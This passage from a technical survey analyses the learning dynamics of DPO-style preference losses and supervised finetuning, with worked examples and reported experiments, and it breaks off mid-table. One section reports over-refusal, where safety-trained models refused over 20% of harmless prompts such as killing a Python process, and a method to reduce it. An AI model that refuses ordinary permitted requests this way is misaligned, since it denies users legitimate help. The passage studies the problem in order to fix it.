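In the running example, the limits are $5/4=1.25$ and $9/5=1.8$, and DPO's ratio of 1 is below both. Setting $d_l=1$ and varying $d_w$ gives the following changes, in units of $\eta$.

| $d_w/d_l$ | Change in $\ell_w$ | Change in $\ell_l$ | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −4 | +3 |
| 1.25 | 0 | −2.75 | +2.75 |
| 1.5 | +1 | −1.5 | +2.5 |
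| 1.8 | +2.2 | 0 | +2.2 |
| 2 | +3 | +1 | +2 |
| 5 | +15 | +16 | −1 |

The margin shrinks when the ratio exceeds 4, because in this example the push towards the preferred response raises the dispreferred one by even more. SFT is the extreme case, with $d_l=0$. An SFT step on the preferred response raises its log-probability by 4 and that of the dispreferred response by 5. SFT on preferred responses alone can therefore raise both, as it did in the AlpacaFarm runs of Tajwar and colleagues. So DPO guarantees that the margin grows, but not every preference loss does. A loss with unequal coefficients guarantees only that the loss itself falls. SimPO, for instance, guarantees only that the length-normalised margin grows.

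Chen and colleagues call the range between the two limits the disentanglement band. They write its edges in terms of the cosine:

$$\rho\,\frac{\|s_l\|}{\|s_w\|}\;\le\;\frac{d_w}{d_l}\;\le\;\frac{1}{\rho}\,\frac{\|s_l\|}{\|s_w\|}$$

The upper edge is $1/\rho^2$ times the lower one, so the width on a logarithmic scale is $2|\log\rho|$, which depends only on the cosine $\rho$. At a cosine of 0.5, the upper edge is four times the lower. At 0.99, it is only 2% higher, and few losses would stay between the edges for long. If the cosine is zero or negative, every pair of positive coefficients moves both responses in the right direction.

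The middle of the band on a logarithmic scale is $\|s_l\|/\|s_w\|$, which is 1.5 here. A ratio at this point can change by the same factor in either direction before it leaves the band, which matters because both the ratio and the band vary from pair to pair and from step to step. Yuan and colleagues arrived at the same ratio by looking for one that always satisfies both conditions. They propose two modified losses, one based on this ratio and a sparse loss that masks tokens.

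For some losses, the coefficients from the previous section change during training so that the ratio $d_w/d_l$ moves through the band. One example is CPO with $\beta=0.1$ and $\lambda=0.02$, with the score vectors held at their values in the running example. At a margin of 0, $d_w=0.07$ and $d_l=0.05$, so the ratio is 1.4, which is inside the band. At a margin of 10, the ratio is 1.74, close to the upper edge. At a margin of 20, it is 2.68, which is above the band, so both responses become more likely.

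Like DPO, DIL-BCE starts at a ratio of 1, so in this example its first step also makes both responses less likely. But once the preferred response has fallen by 0.1 and the dispreferred one by 0.4, $d_w$ has risen to 0.525 and $d_l$ has fallen to 0.401. The ratio is then 1.31, which puts the next step inside the band.

Chen and colleagues tracked both the ratio and the band while training Pythia, Mistral and Qwen2.5 models, and found the same patterns. The cosines were typically positive. CPO had low cosines and so a wide band, but its ratio often reached or passed the upper edge, and both responses became more likely. DIL-BCE's ratio stayed well inside the band, and it preserved the preferred response while suppressing the other, though in some runs only after an early stage. Having a separate term for each response does not guarantee this result. DDRO also has separate terms, but on Pythia-2.8B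 its ratio left the band and it failed to separate the pair.

These runs are a fair test of whether the band is useful for diagnosis, since the losses, models and ratios all varied, but not of whether it can forecast how far each log-probability will move. Chen and colleagues say they use the equations to find the signs of the changes, not to predict exact trajectories.

### Why the two score vectors overlap

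Everything so far takes the inner product as given. To see where it comes from, write each score vector as a sum over its tokens, with $g_{w,t}$ for the gradient of the log-probability of token $t$ in the preferred response and $g_{l,u}$ for that of token $u$ in the dispreferred one:

$$\langle s_w,s_l\rangle=\sum_t\sum_u\langle g_{w,t},g_{l,u}\rangle$$

Each token in one response contributes an inner product with each token in the other. For the parameters of the output layer, every such term is a product of two simpler ones. If the target tokens are $a$ and $b$, the predicted distributions are $p$ and $q$, and the hidden embeddings are $h$ and $h'$, then

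$$\langle g_{w,t},g_{l,u}\rangle_{\text{output layer}}=\langle e_a-p,\;e_b-q\rangle\,\langle h,h'\rangle$$

where $e_a$ is a list with a 1 at token $a$ and 0 everywhere else. When the same token occurs in two similar contexts, the first factor is usually positive because both gradients raise the same logit, and the second is large because the embeddings are alike. A pair of responses to one prompt contains many such matches. Two summaries of the same post, for example, will share names, common words and much of their phrasing.

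At the point where two responses choose different tokens in the same context, the gradients can oppose each other. Yuan and colleagues prove this for responses of one token each, in a model where only the output layer learns and the hidden embedding $h$ stays fixed. They assume that the model spreads its prediction evenly over $M$ tokens, among them the two responses. Then

$$\langle s_w,s_l\rangle=-\frac{1}{M}\|h\|^2,\qquad\|s_w\|^2=\|s_l\|^2=\frac{M-1}{M}\|h\|^2$$

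A DPO step therefore raises the preferred token's log-probability by $\eta d\|h\|^2$ and lowers the dispreferred token's by the same amount. For example, when $M=4$ and $\|h\|^2=1$, the inner product is −0.25 and each squared length is 0.75, so the preferred token's log-probability rises by $(0.75+0.25)\eta d=\eta d$.

The signs of the changes don't depend on the even spread, which only simplifies the formulas. Both tokens are predicted from the same distribution $p$, which cancels in $s_w-s_l$. The step therefore raises the logit of the preferred token $a$ and lowers that of the dispreferred token $b$ by equal amounts, and the preferred token's log-probability changes by $(1-p_a+p_b)\|h\|^2$, which is never negative. Suppose both tokens have probability 0.01, a third has 0.98, and $\|h\|^2=1$. The inner product is now positive, at about 0.94, but the squared length of each score vector is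 about 1.94, so the preferred token's log-probability still rises by their difference, 1.

Razin and colleagues nevertheless observed that the preferred response can become less likely even when responses are one token long, and the same happened in the two-parameter model. Neither case meets the theorem's assumptions. In a full network, training also changes the hidden embedding, which affects the logits of all tokens at once. In the two-parameter model, the three answers share the parameters that set their logits. The theorem thus shows that competition between two tokens in the softmax cannot by itself make the preferred one less likely, so the fall must also depend on further sharing of parameters.

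### Before, at and after the differing token

In longer responses, that sharing comes from the tokens they have in common. Yuan and colleagues analyse two responses that are identical except for one token in the middle, as in "It has a positive sentiment based on my judgement" and the same sentence with "negative". They treat the logits at each position as the quantities that training adjusts, and work out how one DPO step affects each part of the preferred response.

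Before the differing token, the gradients cancel, as they do for any shared beginning under DPO, and the log-probabilities don't change.

At the token where the responses differ, the log-probability of the preferred word rises by $1-p_a+p_b$ times the step size, as in the one-token case. The paper's printed formula has the signs of the two probabilities reversed, apparently by mistake. For example, suppose "positive" has probability 0.9 and "negative" has 0.1. Raising the first logit and lowering the second by a small amount $\epsilon$ raises the log-probability of "positive" by $0.2\epsilon$, which matches the formula here, whereas the printed one gives $1.8\epsilon$. Both formulas are non-negative, so the theorem's conclusion still holds.

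After the differing token, the responses have the same tokens again, but their contexts differ by one word. Following Pal and colleagues, Yuan and colleagues assume that each shared token is at least as likely after the preferred word as after the dispreferred one, and that all other tokens are at most as likely. Under this assumption, the shared tokens in the preferred response lose probability.

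Suppose the model gives the next word, "sentiment", a probability of 0.8 after "positive" and 0.7 after "negative", and only one other word is possible. The residuals, with their signs reversed, are $(0.2,-0.2)$ and $(0.3,-0.3)$. They point in the same direction, and the second is longer. If both contexts share a logit update, as the theorem's formula implies, the step is along the first minus the second, $(-0.1,0.1)$. "Sentiment" then loses 0.04 in log-probability after "positive" and 0.06 after "negative". This is the second case from the DPO table, at the level of one token.

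The whole response becomes less likely only if the losses after the differing token outweigh the gain at that token. At the start, when "positive" and "negative" are equally likely, the gain is 1, and more than 25 later tokens like "sentiment" would be needed to cancel it. Once "positive" has a probability of 0.95 and "negative" 0.05, the gain is only 0.1, and three such tokens are enough. So in this simplified model, the two responses can move in opposite directions at first, as intended, and then both become less likely once the model has learned the word that distinguishes them.

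The result depends heavily on the assumption about the shared ending. If "sentiment" has probability 0.7 after "positive" and 0.8 after "negative", the same calculation gives gains of 0.06 and 0.04, so the shared token becomes more likely in both responses. The theorem covers the usual complaint about DPO, but it does not show that a shared ending always makes the preferred response less likely.

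A shared beginning can also make the score vectors look more alike without doing any harm. Let $c$ be the part of the score vectors that comes from the shared beginning, and write $s_w=c+a$ and $s_l=c+b$, where $a$ and $b$ now stand for the remaining gradients. The change in the preferred response is then proportional to

$$\langle s_w,\,s_w-s_l\rangle=\langle a,\,a-b\rangle+\langle c,\,a-b\rangle$$

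The squared length of $c$ no longer appears. A long shared beginning pushes both the cosine and the ratio of the two lengths towards 1, so it doesn't by itself make the preferred response less likely. The only remaining term that contains $c$ is the cross term $\langle c,a-b\rangle$, which measures whether learning the difference between the responses also disturbs their common beginning. The theorem removes this term by giving each position its own logits, but in a real network it may not be zero. Yuan and colleagues note that even when two responses differ only in their last token, making that token more likely doesn't guarantee that the whole response becomes more likely.

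### Shared endings in GPT-2

Yuan and colleagues tested these predictions with GPT-2 small and the tweet-sentiment data described earlier. They kept only tweets labelled positive or negative, made the correct label the preferred response and flipped the label to get the dispreferred one. They then changed the wording around the label while leaving the task alone:

| Version | Preferred response | What DPO did to it |
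|---|---|---|
| Single token | Positive. | Log-probability rose |
| Short ending | Positive sentiment. | Log-probability fell |
| Long ending | Positive sentiment based on my judgement. | Log-probability fell further |

The cosine between the score vectors followed the same order. With a single token, it dropped quickly and stayed negative throughout training. With a shared ending, it was positive, and it was higher for the longer ending. The token-level comparison in the previous section used a fourth version, with shared words on both sides of the label, and the overlap there came from those words.

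The experiment is well designed because the model has to learn the same information in each version. A theory that attributes the falling log-probability to hard or ambiguous preferences would not predict any difference between the versions. A higher cosine makes a fall easier, but the log-probability falls only when the cosine exceeds $\|s_w\|/\|s_l\|$, so the sign of the change also depends on the lengths of the two score vectors. The results therefore support the mechanism and the ordering of the three versions more directly than they support the exact threshold.

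The responses were also very short and almost identical. Most preference pairs differ in many places, and their contexts grow less alike after the first difference, so it is harder to isolate the effect of each shared word.

### Nine losses on Reddit summaries

To see whether the coefficients matter in larger models, Yuan and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and Llama-3 8B with nine losses on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with pairs of summaries. Besides DPO, IPO, SimPO and CPO, they used five other losses:

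- R-DPO adds a correction for length inside the DPO loss.
- SLiC-HF pushes the two responses apart until the margin reaches a threshold, and adds an SFT term on the preferred one.
- RRHF does the same with length-averaged log-probabilities and a threshold of zero.
- DPOP adds a penalty when the preferred response falls below its log-probability under the reference model.
- SPPO gives each response its own squared-error target.

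The table compares the ratio of the coefficients with the results reported for Mistral 7B. For SimPO and IPO, these results are for the average log-probability per token.

| Loss | $d_w/d_l$ | Preferred response |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, R-DPO | 1 | Fell |
| SPPO | Above 1 | Rose |
| CPO, SLiC-HF, RRHF | Raised by the SFT term | Rose |
| DPOP | Above 1 when the preferred response is below its reference value, otherwise 1 | Rose |
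| SimPO, IPO (averaged over tokens) | $\lvert y_l\rvert/\lvert y_w\rvert$ | Fell |

The pattern fits the equations. All five losses that raised the preferred response give it extra weight, and none of the losses with equal coefficients raised it in this comparison, though another of their runs on the same data ended with both responses higher. SPPO is the most informative case. Its ratio is

$$\frac{d_w}{d_l}=\frac{\beta^{-1}-\ell_w}{\beta^{-1}+\ell_l}$$

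where $\beta^{-1}$ is a large constant. With $\beta^{-1}=1000$ and log-probabilities of −150 and −180, for instance, the ratio is $1150/820$, or about 1.4. In the running example, that would fall inside the band. Yuan and colleagues found that SPPO raised the preferred response and lowered the dispreferred one, which is the outcome that a ratio inside the band produces. The ratio could not have told them this in advance. A higher $d_w/d_l$ makes it easier for the preferred response to rise and harder for the dispreferred one to fall, so whether both happen depends on the score vectors as well.

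The results for CPO, SLiC-HF and RRHF are weaker evidence for the theory because these losses contain an SFT term that is meant to make the preferred response more likely, and almost any account of training would predict that it does. In SLiC-HF and RRHF, $d_l$ drops to zero once a pair passes the threshold, so the update for that pair is then only SFT.

SimPO and IPO are harder to judge. Yuan and colleagues argue that dividing by length should help when the two responses differ greatly in length, because the longer response would otherwise tend to have a much longer score vector. How much it helps depends on how the score vector grows with the number of tokens. Suppose the dispreferred response is twice as long as the preferred one, so SimPO's ratio is 2. If doubling a response doubles the length of its score vector, the middle of the band is also 2, exactly matching SimPO's ratio. But if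 the token gradients are largely unrelated, the length of their sum grows with the square root of the number of tokens. The middle of the band is then about 1.41, and SimPO is above it by the same factor that DPO is below it.

In the experiment, both average log-probabilities fell. Yuan and colleagues call this expected because SimPO and the averaged IPO constrain only the length-normalised margin. But that margin could have grown just as well if both averages had risen, so this explains why they could fall but not why they did. Predicting the direction would require the two lengths and the inner product for these summaries.

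For all nine losses, the two log-probabilities rose and fell together from step to step, even where their long-run trends differed. A positive inner product would produce this pattern, because any update that makes one summary of a post more likely tends to do the same for another summary of that post. Most of those updates come from other posts in the dataset, whose forces add to those of the pair.

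## Tracing the effect on responses outside the training data, with supervised finetuning as the case

An SFT step on the answer to one question also changes the probability of every answer to every other question. The inner product of the two score vectors predicts this change but doesn't explain it. Ren and Sutherland split the change into three factors: how wrong the model was about the training example, how strongly the network links the two inputs, and what the model already predicted for the input we observe.

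### The three factors

Start with outputs of a single token. The model takes a step on a training input $x_u$ with target token $y_u$, and we watch its prediction on another input $x_o$. The changes in log-probability for all $V$ tokens in the vocabulary form one list:

$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x_o)\approx-\eta\,A(x_o)\,K(x_o,x_u)\,G(x_u,y_u)$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. $G$ is the residual on the training example, the predicted distribution minus the target.

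$K$ is the empirical neural tangent kernel, a $V\times V$ matrix. Its entry in row $v$ and column $v'$ is the inner product of the gradient of logit $v$ on the observed input $x_o$ and the gradient of logit $v'$ on the training input. Multiplying $-\eta G$ by $K$ gives the changes in the observed input's logits. If the two inputs' logits depend on the parameters in unrelated ways, the entries are near zero and the step hardly changes the logits on $x_o$.

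$A$ turns changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities. It equals $I-\mathbf 1\pi^\top$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones and $\pi$ is the current distribution on $x_o$. Multiplying the vector of logit changes by $A$ subtracts their probability-weighted average from each one. In *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, Ren calls the three factors prediction gap ($G$), similarity ($K$) and normalization ($A$).

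Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens and the kernel is $k$ times the identity. The model predicts $(0.5,0.3,0.2)$ on the training input, where token 1 is the target, and $(0.2,0.5,0.3)$ on the observed input.

1. The residual is $(0.5,0.3,0.2)-(1,0,0)=(-0.5,0.3,0.2)$.
2. The observed logits therefore change by $\eta k\cdot(0.5,-0.3,-0.2)$.
3. The weighted average of these changes is $0.2(0.5)-0.5(0.3)-0.3(0.2)=-0.11$, in units of $\eta k$.
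4. Subtracting the average gives log-probability changes of $\eta k\cdot(0.61,-0.19,-0.09)$.

With $\eta k=0.1$, the formula predicts $(0.061,-0.019,-0.009)$, and recomputing the softmax gives $(0.0605,-0.0195,-0.0095)$.

The effect of the same step depends on the model's distribution on $x_o$. If that distribution is $(0.9,0.06,0.04)$, token 1 gains only $0.076\eta k$. If it is $(0.05,0.9,0.05)$, token 3 gains $0.055\eta k$ even though its logit falls, because token 2's logit falls further.

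The formula requires $A$ as written here. The matrix Ren and Sutherland write out entry by entry in their proof is its transpose. In this example, the transpose would leave the logit changes as they were, because the residuals sum to zero. The new probabilities would then not sum to one, even to first order.

A kernel of $k$ times the identity is exactly right when only the output layer learns, and $k$ is then the inner product of the two hidden embeddings. In a full network, the off-diagonal entries matter too. In the earlier two-parameter model, the logit gradients of A, B and C were $(1,0)$, $(2,1)$ and $(-3,-1)$, so the kernel is

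$$K=\begin{pmatrix}1&2&-3\\2&5&-7\\-3&-7&10\end{pmatrix}$$

For an SFT step on A, the residual is $(-\tfrac23,\tfrac13,\tfrac13)$ and $-KG$ is $(1,2,-3)$. Multiplying by $\eta=0.1$ gives changes of +0.1, +0.2 and −0.3, which match those computed from the inner products. B rose more than the target A because of the kernel's off-diagonal entries. If the kernel had been a positive multiple of the identity, B would have fallen.

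The kernel can also link different inputs. Ren and Sutherland show this with a small image classifier trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. A training step on an image of a 4 made the label "4" more likely for other 4s, and also for 9s, where that label is wrong. The prediction hardly changed for digits that don't look like a 4.

### From one token to a whole response

A response of $L$ tokens poses $L$ prediction problems, each with a different input. Ren and Sutherland handle this by joining the prompt and response into one sequence, $\chi$. A causal mask inside the network stops the prediction at each position from using later tokens, so a single pass over the sequence gives all the predictions. For position $m$ of the observed response, the change is a sum over the positions of the training response:

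$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid\chi_o)_m\approx-\eta\sum_{l=1}^{L}A_m(\chi_o)\,K_{m,l}(\chi_o,\chi_u)\,G_l(\chi_u)$$

The change for the whole observed response is the sum of the entries for its actual tokens, one at each position. Since $\chi$ contains the response as well as the prompt, the kernel can differ between two answers to the same question. The formula assumes that the text of both responses is fixed, as it is in SFT.

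Computing this kernel in full is impractical. Two responses of 100 tokens have 10,000 pairs of positions, and with a vocabulary of 50,000, each pair has a matrix of 2.5 billion entries. The inner product of the two score vectors gives the same total with two backward passes. The three factors help explain a change, and help us guess its direction when we know roughly how similar the two responses are.

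The formula covers one step, but training takes thousands. To reason about whole training curves, Ren and Sutherland assume that the relative influence of one training example on different observed examples stays fairly stable. If a step on an answer affects a rephrasing of that answer more than it affects a random sentence early in training, it should still do so later. This is weaker than assuming the kernel stays constant, which they think may be too strong for finetuning. They checked the assumption on MNIST and, more indirectly, on language models.

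### Building a probing set

There are too many possible responses to track them all, so we record the log-probabilities of a fixed collection, called a probing set, during training. The model trains on the target but not on the other responses in the set. For each prompt, Ren and Sutherland used 14 types of response, which the table groups into ten rows.

| Probe | Source | What its curve helps to show |
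|---|---|---|
| Preferred response | Dataset (the SFT target) | The direct push |
| Initial response | The model before finetuning | Drift away from the starting model |
| Dispreferred response | Dataset | Effect on another plausible answer |
| Rephrasing with the same meaning | ChatGPT, or the model itself | Whether learning carries over to new wording |
| Rephrasing with the same format | ChatGPT, told to change the meaning | Whether learning carries over to new content |
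| Preferred response to another training prompt | Dataset | Whether trained answers spread to other prompts |
| Preferred response to a test prompt | Dataset | The same, for an answer the model never trained on |
| Random English sentence | ChatGPT | Effect on fluent English in general |
| Shuffled preferred response | Its words in random order | Effect of the words without their order |
| Shuffled random sentence | Its words in random order | Effect on text that is neither fluent nor related |

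For example, one prompt is a conversation about removing cigarette smell from a room, and its random sentence is about a purple cat dancing under the night sky. The random and shuffled probes have the same number of words as the preferred response, which matters because longer text has a lower log-probability.

The starting levels still differ, so how far the curves move is more informative than how high they are. The most useful comparisons are between probes that differ in only one respect. For example, answers to other training prompts and answers to test prompts are both good answers to the wrong question, but the model has trained only on the answers to training prompts. If the two curves diverge, that training is the likely reason.

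ChatGPT's rephrasings separate format from meaning less cleanly. In the cigarette example, the ones meant to keep only the format also kept the meaning. So a difference between the two kinds of rephrasing, or the lack of one, may be weak evidence about format and meaning.

A second probing set, built from test prompts, shows how much of an effect depends on the prompt being in the training data. Results for individual prompts are also worth keeping, because an average over hundreds of prompts can rise while the values for many of them fall.

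### What rises and what falls during SFT

Ren and Sutherland trained on 5,000 randomly chosen examples and built probes for 500 of them. They ran the experiment on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and on UltraFeedback, using Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters. They measured the probes' log-probabilities every 25 updates (100 examples) and averaged them by type.

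The log-probability of the preferred response rose throughout, as we would expect for the training target. In the run with reported figures, the average rose from −130 to −90.

The probability of most other fluent responses rose slightly and then fell. These included the dispreferred response, ChatGPT's rephrasings of the preferred one, answers to test prompts and even the random English sentences. The probability of the random sentences began to fall earlier than that of the answers to test prompts. Ren and Sutherland suggest this is because the test answers are written as replies, like the training targets, while most of the random sentences are descriptions.

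The log-probabilities of the shuffled texts started very low and fell from the beginning. The log-probabilities of answers to other training prompts kept rising, though more slowly than the correct answer's. The trends were similar across the models.

Ren and Sutherland explain these curves by two opposing pressures. A training step on the target response raises the probability of similar responses through the kernel, but it also lowers the probability of every other response because probabilities must sum to one. Shuffled text is so unlike the target that it gets almost no upward pressure. For similar responses, the upward pressure is stronger at first, but it weakens as the model learns the target and the residual shrinks, until the downward pressure is stronger.

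The last step of this explanation is incomplete. In the formula, the pull and the push come from the same residual. If the residual halves while $A$ and $K$ stay fixed, every predicted change halves, but none changes sign. For a curve to turn around, the residual must change direction, or $A$ or $K$ must change.

One way this could happen is that the model learns common words before specific ones. Suppose a target and its rephrasing have two words each, of which the first is the same and the second differs, and that the model has two options at each position. Let the kernel be the identity at each position and zero between positions. If the model gives the shared word probability $p$ and the target's second word probability $q$, a step changes the log-probability of the rephrasing by

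$$\eta\big(2(1-p)^2-2q(1-q)\big)$$

At $p=0.4$ and $q=0.5$, this is $+0.22\eta$, so the rephrasing becomes more likely along with the target. Later, at $p=0.9$ and $q=0.6$, it is $-0.46\eta$, so the rephrasing becomes less likely. By then the model has little left to learn about the shared word, and most of the remaining update affects the word where the two responses differ. Curves for individual tokens could show whether this happens in real training.

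The evidence for the pull itself is better. When Ren and Sutherland trained on the preferred responses, rephrasings of those responses lost probability more slowly after the first updates than the model's initial response did, while rephrasings of the dispreferred responses did not. The pattern reversed when they trained on the dispreferred responses instead. General drift in the model can't easily explain this, because they used the same probes and changed only the training target.

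Similarity inside the model need not match similarity of meaning. Training on a ChatGPT rephrasing raised the probability of other ChatGPT-written text more than that of the original response, even when the meanings were very different. Ren and Sutherland suggest that ChatGPT's preferred phrases may act as a fingerprint. This complicates the use of ChatGPT's rephrasings as probes, since they change the author along with the wording.

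### Do trained answers spread to other questions?

Because answers to other training prompts steadily became more likely, Ren and Sutherland proposed a possible cause of hallucination, the production of false or unsupported statements. If training on the answer to question B also makes that answer more likely after question A, the model might use facts or phrases from B when it answers A.

Some of the evidence supports the hypothesis. The log-probabilities of these mismatched pairs kept rising even though the model never trained on them, while those of answers to test prompts rose and then fell. Training on an answer under its own prompt therefore seems to raise its probability under other prompts too. Ren and Sutherland also cite a 2024 finding by Gekhman and colleagues that teaching a model new facts through SFT tends to increase hallucination. This finding is consistent with the hypothesis,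 but other mechanisms could produce the same result.

On the training prompts, the curve for the correct answer rose faster than the curve for the mismatched one, so the odds moved in favor of the correct answer. The curves therefore don't show the wrong answer becoming more competitive. Users mostly ask questions that are not in the training data, and those questions have no trained correct answer with this advantage. But neither probing set pairs an unseen question with a trained answer, because the set built from test prompts also takes its responses from outside the training data.

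Using whole-response log-probabilities has another problem. The model may memorise how a mismatched answer continues, which makes the later tokens very likely given the earlier ones, while the first few tokens remain as unlikely as before. The total log-probability would then rise even though the model was no more likely to start giving that answer.

An experimenter could test the hypothesis directly by adding distinctive invented facts to some training answers, finetuning the model, and counting how often those facts appear in the answers it writes to unrelated questions. A second model, trained without the invented facts, would provide the baseline. Until someone runs such a test, the hypothesis is plausible, but the SFT curves support only its first step, that trained answers become more likely after the wrong prompts.

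### Refusals that spread to harmless prompts

Refusals are a visible example of an answer spreading to the wrong prompts. During safety training, developers teach a model to give much the same refusal to many harmful requests. Afterwards it may also refuse harmless requests that look similar, such as how to kill a Python process. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the three-factor formula to explain this over-refusal.

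After finetuning on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 toxic prompts paired with refusals, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B rejected more than 90% of harmful prompts, and Qwen2.5-1.5B rejected more than 75%. But the models also refused over 20% of prompts that only seemed toxic. The two refusal rates rose together during training. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the probability of refusing an ordinary question about hurricanes reached about 10% in the early and middle stages.

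To apply the formula, Lu and colleagues look only at the first token of the response, which largely determines whether the model refuses. They measure the kernel by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and divide by the norm of a prompt's kernel with itself. Using 25 toxic, 25 seemingly toxic and 25 ordinary prompts, they found that the kernel between toxic and seemingly toxic prompts was high and fairly stable throughout training. On this account, nothing in SFT separates the two groups, so each step that trains the model to refuse a toxic prompt also makes it more likely to refuse harmless prompts that resemble it.

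The norm is never negative, so it measures how strong the link is but not whether the step makes refusal more or less likely on the other prompt. Separate measurements show that refusal rates rose. A stronger test of the explanation is to weaken the link and see whether over-refusal falls.

Before the safety training, Lu and colleagues add a stage that pushes the hidden activations of toxic and seemingly toxic prompts apart at a middle layer while keeping the later layers frozen. They prove, under several assumptions, that the similarity of these activations sets an upper limit on the size of the kernel. Lowering that limit doesn't guarantee that the kernel shrinks, so the argument also depends on measurements. They report that the extra stage reduced over-refusal while preserving safety, with little loss of general ability.

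One of the five over-refusal benchmarks, XSTest, offers weak support for this claim because the extra stage trains on the same 250 seemingly toxic prompts that the evaluation uses. The other four better show whether the separation carries over to new prompts. The comparison also includes a model that had the XSTest prompts added to its ordinary SFT data, which helps separate the effect of the new stage from the effect of seeing the prompts.

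### How hard SFT pushes on unlikely targets

Over-refusal concerns the kernel, while a separate debate about the residual is over whether SFT pushes too hard on targets to which the model assigns low probability. *On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) argues that it does, by rewriting SFT as a form of reinforcement learning.

In reinforcement learning, the model samples a response $y$, receives a reward $r(x,y)$, and follows the average of $r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ over its own samples. This average is the policy gradient. SFT instead uses a fixed target $y^*$. To put the SFT gradient in the same form, we write it as a sum over all responses and multiply and divide by the model's probability:

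$$\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)=\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\frac{\mathbb 1[y=y^*]}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

The right side is a policy gradient with a reward of 1 for an exact match with the target and 0 otherwise, weighted by one over the response's probability. Wu and colleagues conclude that unlikely targets produce excessively large gradients, which destabilise training and lead the model to overfit rare examples. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes the same weight as a source of unbounded variance.

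The rewriting is correct, but this conclusion does not follow from it. If a target has probability 0.01, a model that samples its own responses will produce it about once in 100 tries, and the weight of 100 exactly offsets this rarity. SFT trains on the target directly with a coefficient of 1 instead of sampling responses from the model, so it has none of the variance that such sampling would create. The residual at each token also stays bounded, however unlikely the token is.

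SFT does push harder on unlikely tokens than on likely ones, and a developer might still want to change that. Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), the method that Wu and colleagues propose, multiplies each token's loss by the token's current probability and treats that probability as a constant during differentiation:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{DFT}}=-\sum_t\text{sg}\big(\pi_\theta(y^*_t\mid x,y^*_{<t})\big)\log\pi_\theta(y^*_t\mid x,y^*_{<t})$$

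Here $\text{sg}$ is the stop-gradient operator. The gradient of each term is minus the gradient of the token's probability, whereas in SFT it is minus the gradient of the token's log-probability. *GFT* (2026) accepts the inverse-probability argument but applies the correction only to tokens below a confidence threshold $\tau$, leaving the others with the full SFT gradient.

The next table gives the size of the push on the target token's logit. It is $1-p$ under SFT and $p(1-p)$ under DFT, where $p$ is the token's probability. The threshold of 0.2 is only an example.

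| Probability of the target token | SFT | DFT | Correction only below 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.01 |

DFT therefore pushes hardest on tokens to which the model gives a probability of 50%. It pushes equally weakly on tokens at 1% and at 99%, although the model has far more to learn from those at 1%.

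This worked well for mathematics. Wu and colleagues trained five models on 100,000 worked solutions and tested them on five benchmarks. The average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was 15.92% before finetuning, 18.01% after SFT and 31.58% after DFT. The other four models also had higher average accuracy after DFT than after SFT. In code generation, DFT raised the average score of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B across programming languages from 57.76% to 62.30%, while the score after SFT was almost unchanged at 57.62%.

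These results support the weighting more than the derivation. The derivation applies to whole responses, but weighting each whole response by its probability left the mathematics average at 15.75%, slightly below the untrained model. The probabilities are so small that the training signal almost vanishes. A response of 100 tokens, each with probability one half, would get a weight of about $10^{-30}$. Weighting by token is a different method, though *Aligning LLMs with Biomedical Knowledge using Balanced Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives a token-by-token version of the derivation.

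DFT did worse than SFT when the model had to learn new facts. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions people had asked online, accuracy was 31.24% before finetuning, 36.62% after SFT and 30.14% after DFT. This is unsurprising given the table, since DFT hardly pushes the tokens that carry an unfamiliar fact. Wu and colleagues recommend ordinary SFT for this purpose. *Beyond Log Likelihood* (2025) concludes more broadly that the best loss depends on how capable the model already is in the domain.

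After DFT, more tokens in the training set had very high or very low probabilities, and the very unlikely ones included common words and punctuation. DFT never directly pushes a target token down, so a token that became less likely must have lost probability through steps on other tokens. Those effects pass through the kernel, and DFT pushes an unlikely token up too weakly to reverse them.

Because the token weights come from the model as it trains, a token that becomes less likely also gets a smaller weight, which can make it harder for its probability to recover. *PriFT* (2026) reports that DFT moves the model further from its pretrained state than SFT does and suppresses unlikely tokens more strongly. To address this, it takes the token weights from a frozen copy of the pretrained model. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* instead keeps DFT's changing weights and adds a penalty for moving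 away from the reference model. According to *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own system, this combination was practical for finetuning a model with 744 billion parameters.

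## Where probability goes when a response is pushed down

The DPO loss does not determine where lost probability goes. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, prove that a model that minimises the loss still minimises it if the probabilities of all of a prompt's responses in the data fall by the same factor. The freed probability can go to any other responses, including better answers or nonsense. Where it goes depends on the update, and much of that follows from the softmax alone.

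### Four tokens and one push

Pushing a token down means moving the logits up the gradient of that token's cross-entropy loss, which is the residual. If the model gives each token $v$ a probability $p_v$, a push of size $\epsilon$ against token $y$ changes the logits by

$$\Delta z_v=\epsilon\,(p_v-\mathbb 1[v=y])$$

The logit of $y$ falls by $\epsilon(1-p_y)$. Every other logit rises in proportion to its token's probability, so the logit of the most likely other token rises most.

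Suppose four tokens have probabilities 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01, and we push against the last one with $\epsilon=1$. The logits change by +0.70, +0.20, +0.09 and −0.99. Multiplying each probability by $e$ to the power of its change gives 1.410, 0.244, 0.098 and 0.004, which add up to 1.756. Dividing by this total gives new probabilities of about 0.803, 0.139, 0.056 and 0.002. The table also gives the results of pushing against two of the other tokens instead.

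| Token pushed down | 0.70 becomes | 0.20 becomes | 0.09 becomes | 0.01 becomes |
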